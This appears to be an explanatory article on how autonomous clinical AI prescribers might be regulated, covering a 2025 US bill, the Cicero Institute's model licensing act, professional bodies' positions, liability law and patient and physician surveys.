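The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill by the Arizona congressman David Schweikert, would let an AI count as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs if the state authorised it and the FDA approved, cleared or authorised the technology. The bill sets no level of supervision and no test of its own, so both would depend on the state's and the FDA's decisions. The House sent it to committee in January 2025, and it appears to have gone no further. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless it passes first.

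The Cicero Institute's *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) is far more detailed. It is a model law, which a state legislature would have to enact before it had any force. The version of August 2026 would license companies that run clinical AI and distinguish four roles:

| Role | What the AI may do | When the company needs a licence |
|---|---|---|
| Informational | Give information without suggesting a clinical action | Never |
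| Advisory | Suggest diagnoses or treatments to a clinician or patient | Only for critical or time-sensitive conditions, and only if its advice replaces independent judgement |
| Supervised autonomous | Carry out a diagnosis or treatment while a clinician can intervene | Always, except for preventive care without orders for drugs, tests or devices |
| Fully autonomous | Diagnose, treat or prescribe without a human in each case | Always |

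Both autonomous roles could prescribe any drug except controlled substances, within the scope of the company's licence. Even the supervised role does not require a clinician to review actions beforehand, only to be able to intervene.

The advisory exemption is a weak point because the model act classifies conditions by how they appear at the time, not by what doctors later discover. If a patient on lisinopril tells a chatbot that she feels a little dizzy, this looks like a routine problem with a chronic condition, so the company needs no licence to advise her, even if her potassium is dangerously high.

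Here, a state official would publish benchmarks at least as high as the performance of a reasonably prudent clinician in the same specialty. A company could move its system from supervised to fully autonomous operation by submitting data showing that it meets them. The benchmarks may include calibration but don't have to, so a state could grant full autonomy without testing self-assessment.

The first licence would be provisional, normally for two years. During that time the official could require doctors to review a set number of cases, but would not have to. If the official missed the deadline for a decision, usually 90 days after a complete application, the company would automatically get a provisional licence for up to another 90 days. The company would only have to swear that it met the minimum requirements. An autonomous prescriber could start prescribing before the state had judged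 its evidence.

The voting rule would make supervision easier to loosen than to tighten. A general rule that materially restricts what these systems may do would need six votes on a nine-member board, a two-thirds majority that loosening a rule would not need. It would also need written findings of a risk to patients and proof that no less restrictive measure would work. The board would have four clinicians, one member of the public and four experts in fields such as health technology and patient safety, so the four experts could together block a restriction that everyone else supported.

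The Cicero Institute defends the threshold as protection against clinicians who want to keep out competitors. That risk is real, but the rule doesn't guard against companies that sell clinical AI, which also have money at stake. The official could still suspend a single company's licence without a two-thirds vote if the company's safety record got worse.

### What professional bodies want

The American Medical Association (AMA) adopted policies in June 2026 under which AI should assist doctors and not make decisions autonomously. According to the Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*, a tool must work within a physician-led team, at the direction of the treating physician, and have auditable data showing that it is safe and effective. The policies would therefore still require a doctor, however good the data. In a newspaper article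 about Utah's pilot, quoted in Henry's *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*, the AMA's chief executive also called for "meaningful oversight" of such technologies.

The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license US doctors, took a similar position in 2024. It holds doctors responsible for how they use AI and expects them to be able to explain why they followed its advice. Accepting a recommendation without a reason may fall below the standard of care even if the patient does well. This gives doctors a motive to check the AI's advice, but it also places on them the burden that the *BMJ* critique objects to.

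Oversight by medical boards works less well when no doctor is involved, because the boards can discipline only people who hold their licences. The Cicero model act would go further and bar other licensing boards from requiring supervision of licensed AI services, so an objection like the Utah board's would have no legal weight.

The World Health Organization's 2021 guidance on AI for health says humans should remain in control of medical decisions. It also describes a "human warranty", in which patients and clinicians help evaluate a system and regulators establish points of human supervision before and after its release. This leaves room for less supervision of individual decisions, as long as people continue to monitor the system as a whole.

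### Who is liable for an error

As long as a doctor approves every output, the law mostly treats the AI as another source of advice. If she signs a dangerous prescription renewal that a reasonably careful doctor would have stopped, she may be negligent, and a hospital that employs her will usually share the liability.

A clinician's share of the liability should shrink as supervision loosens. Suppose a hospital has her read 50 of last month's 1,000 prescription renewals. She could hardly be at fault for an error in the other 950, which she never saw. The patient's lawyer would ask why the hospital chose this system, why it thought a 5% sample was enough, and whether it ignored any warning signs. This is an inference from ordinary negligence law, since courts have decided very few cases about clinical AI.

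When clinical AI operates fully autonomously, the developer becomes the natural defendant. AMA policy since 2019 has been that developers of autonomous clinical AI must accept liability for its failures and carry insurance. The EU's revised product liability directive, which applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, explicitly covers software, including AI. Product liability claims are harder for US patients, because courts there have often been reluctant to treat software as a product. The FDA's discussion paper raises the idea of comparing a device with a typical clinician, but Digital Health Insights points out that it is unclear how this would fit with legal liability.

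The Cicero model act would make the licensed company liable and hold it to the same standard of care as a human clinician. The act tells companies to consider the number of patients when arranging insurance, but its example of adequate coverage is $1 million per incident and $3 million in total. Three large claims could use that up, and a faulty model can injure many patients before anyone notices. The act would also give patients less protection during the provisional period, when the system is least proven, by capping damages for pain and suffering except in cases of gross negligence or worse.

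### What patients and health workers want

Townsend, Hodge and colleagues (2025), in *Cautious optimism*, asked 20 people in the UK about medical AI in late 2024, through interviews or long questionnaires. They deliberately chose a varied group, and 17 of the 20 identified with at least one minority or marginalised group. The study helps identify what worries people, but not how common each view is. Participants considered the example of a system that interviews emergency patients and suggests tests, which a clinician then approves or changes.

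Several participants thought supervision should depend on the risk. One would let automated systems work alone on low-stakes tasks but wanted a human always involved in critical fields, including healthcare. Another thought some individual decisions needed no human involvement. Others wanted a health professional to review every recommendation. One participant found unsupervised decisions worrying but added that avoiding supervision was "the point of having the system".

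Others feared having no human to turn to. One worried that patients would have to use an app to reach a doctor, which would shut out people without an internet connection. Another thought it would be harder to argue her case with a robot than with a person, and a third worried about not knowing how to stop a robotic system that became violent. Several doubted that a system would understand their accent or believe their account of their symptoms. Escalation that depends on the system detecting a problem protects these patients poorly, because the problem may be that the system has misunderstood them.

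All the participants considered it very important to know when they were dealing with an AI. The Cicero model act would require autonomous services to tell patients this, but it would guarantee them little access to a human. Patients of a supervised system could ask for a human review, possibly at extra cost or after a delay. Patients of a fully autonomous system would be told only that they may seek care elsewhere, which would be little help in a town with no doctor.

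Respondents to larger surveys also preferred human decisions. The Pew Research Center surveyed 11,004 US adults in December 2022, and 60% said they would be uncomfortable if their own provider relied on AI to diagnose disease and recommend treatments. Busch and colleagues surveyed more than 13,000 hospital patients in 43 countries in 2023, and a large majority preferred doctors to lead decisions, even if accuracy was slightly lower. Both surveys are several years old, and neither covered a task as narrow as renewing a familiar prescription.

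There is less evidence about health workers. In an AMA survey of 1,183 US physicians in late 2024, 47% ranked increased oversight as the regulatory step that would most increase their trust in AI. The question was about regulation, so the answers don't show how many of an AI's decisions those physicians would want to check themselves.
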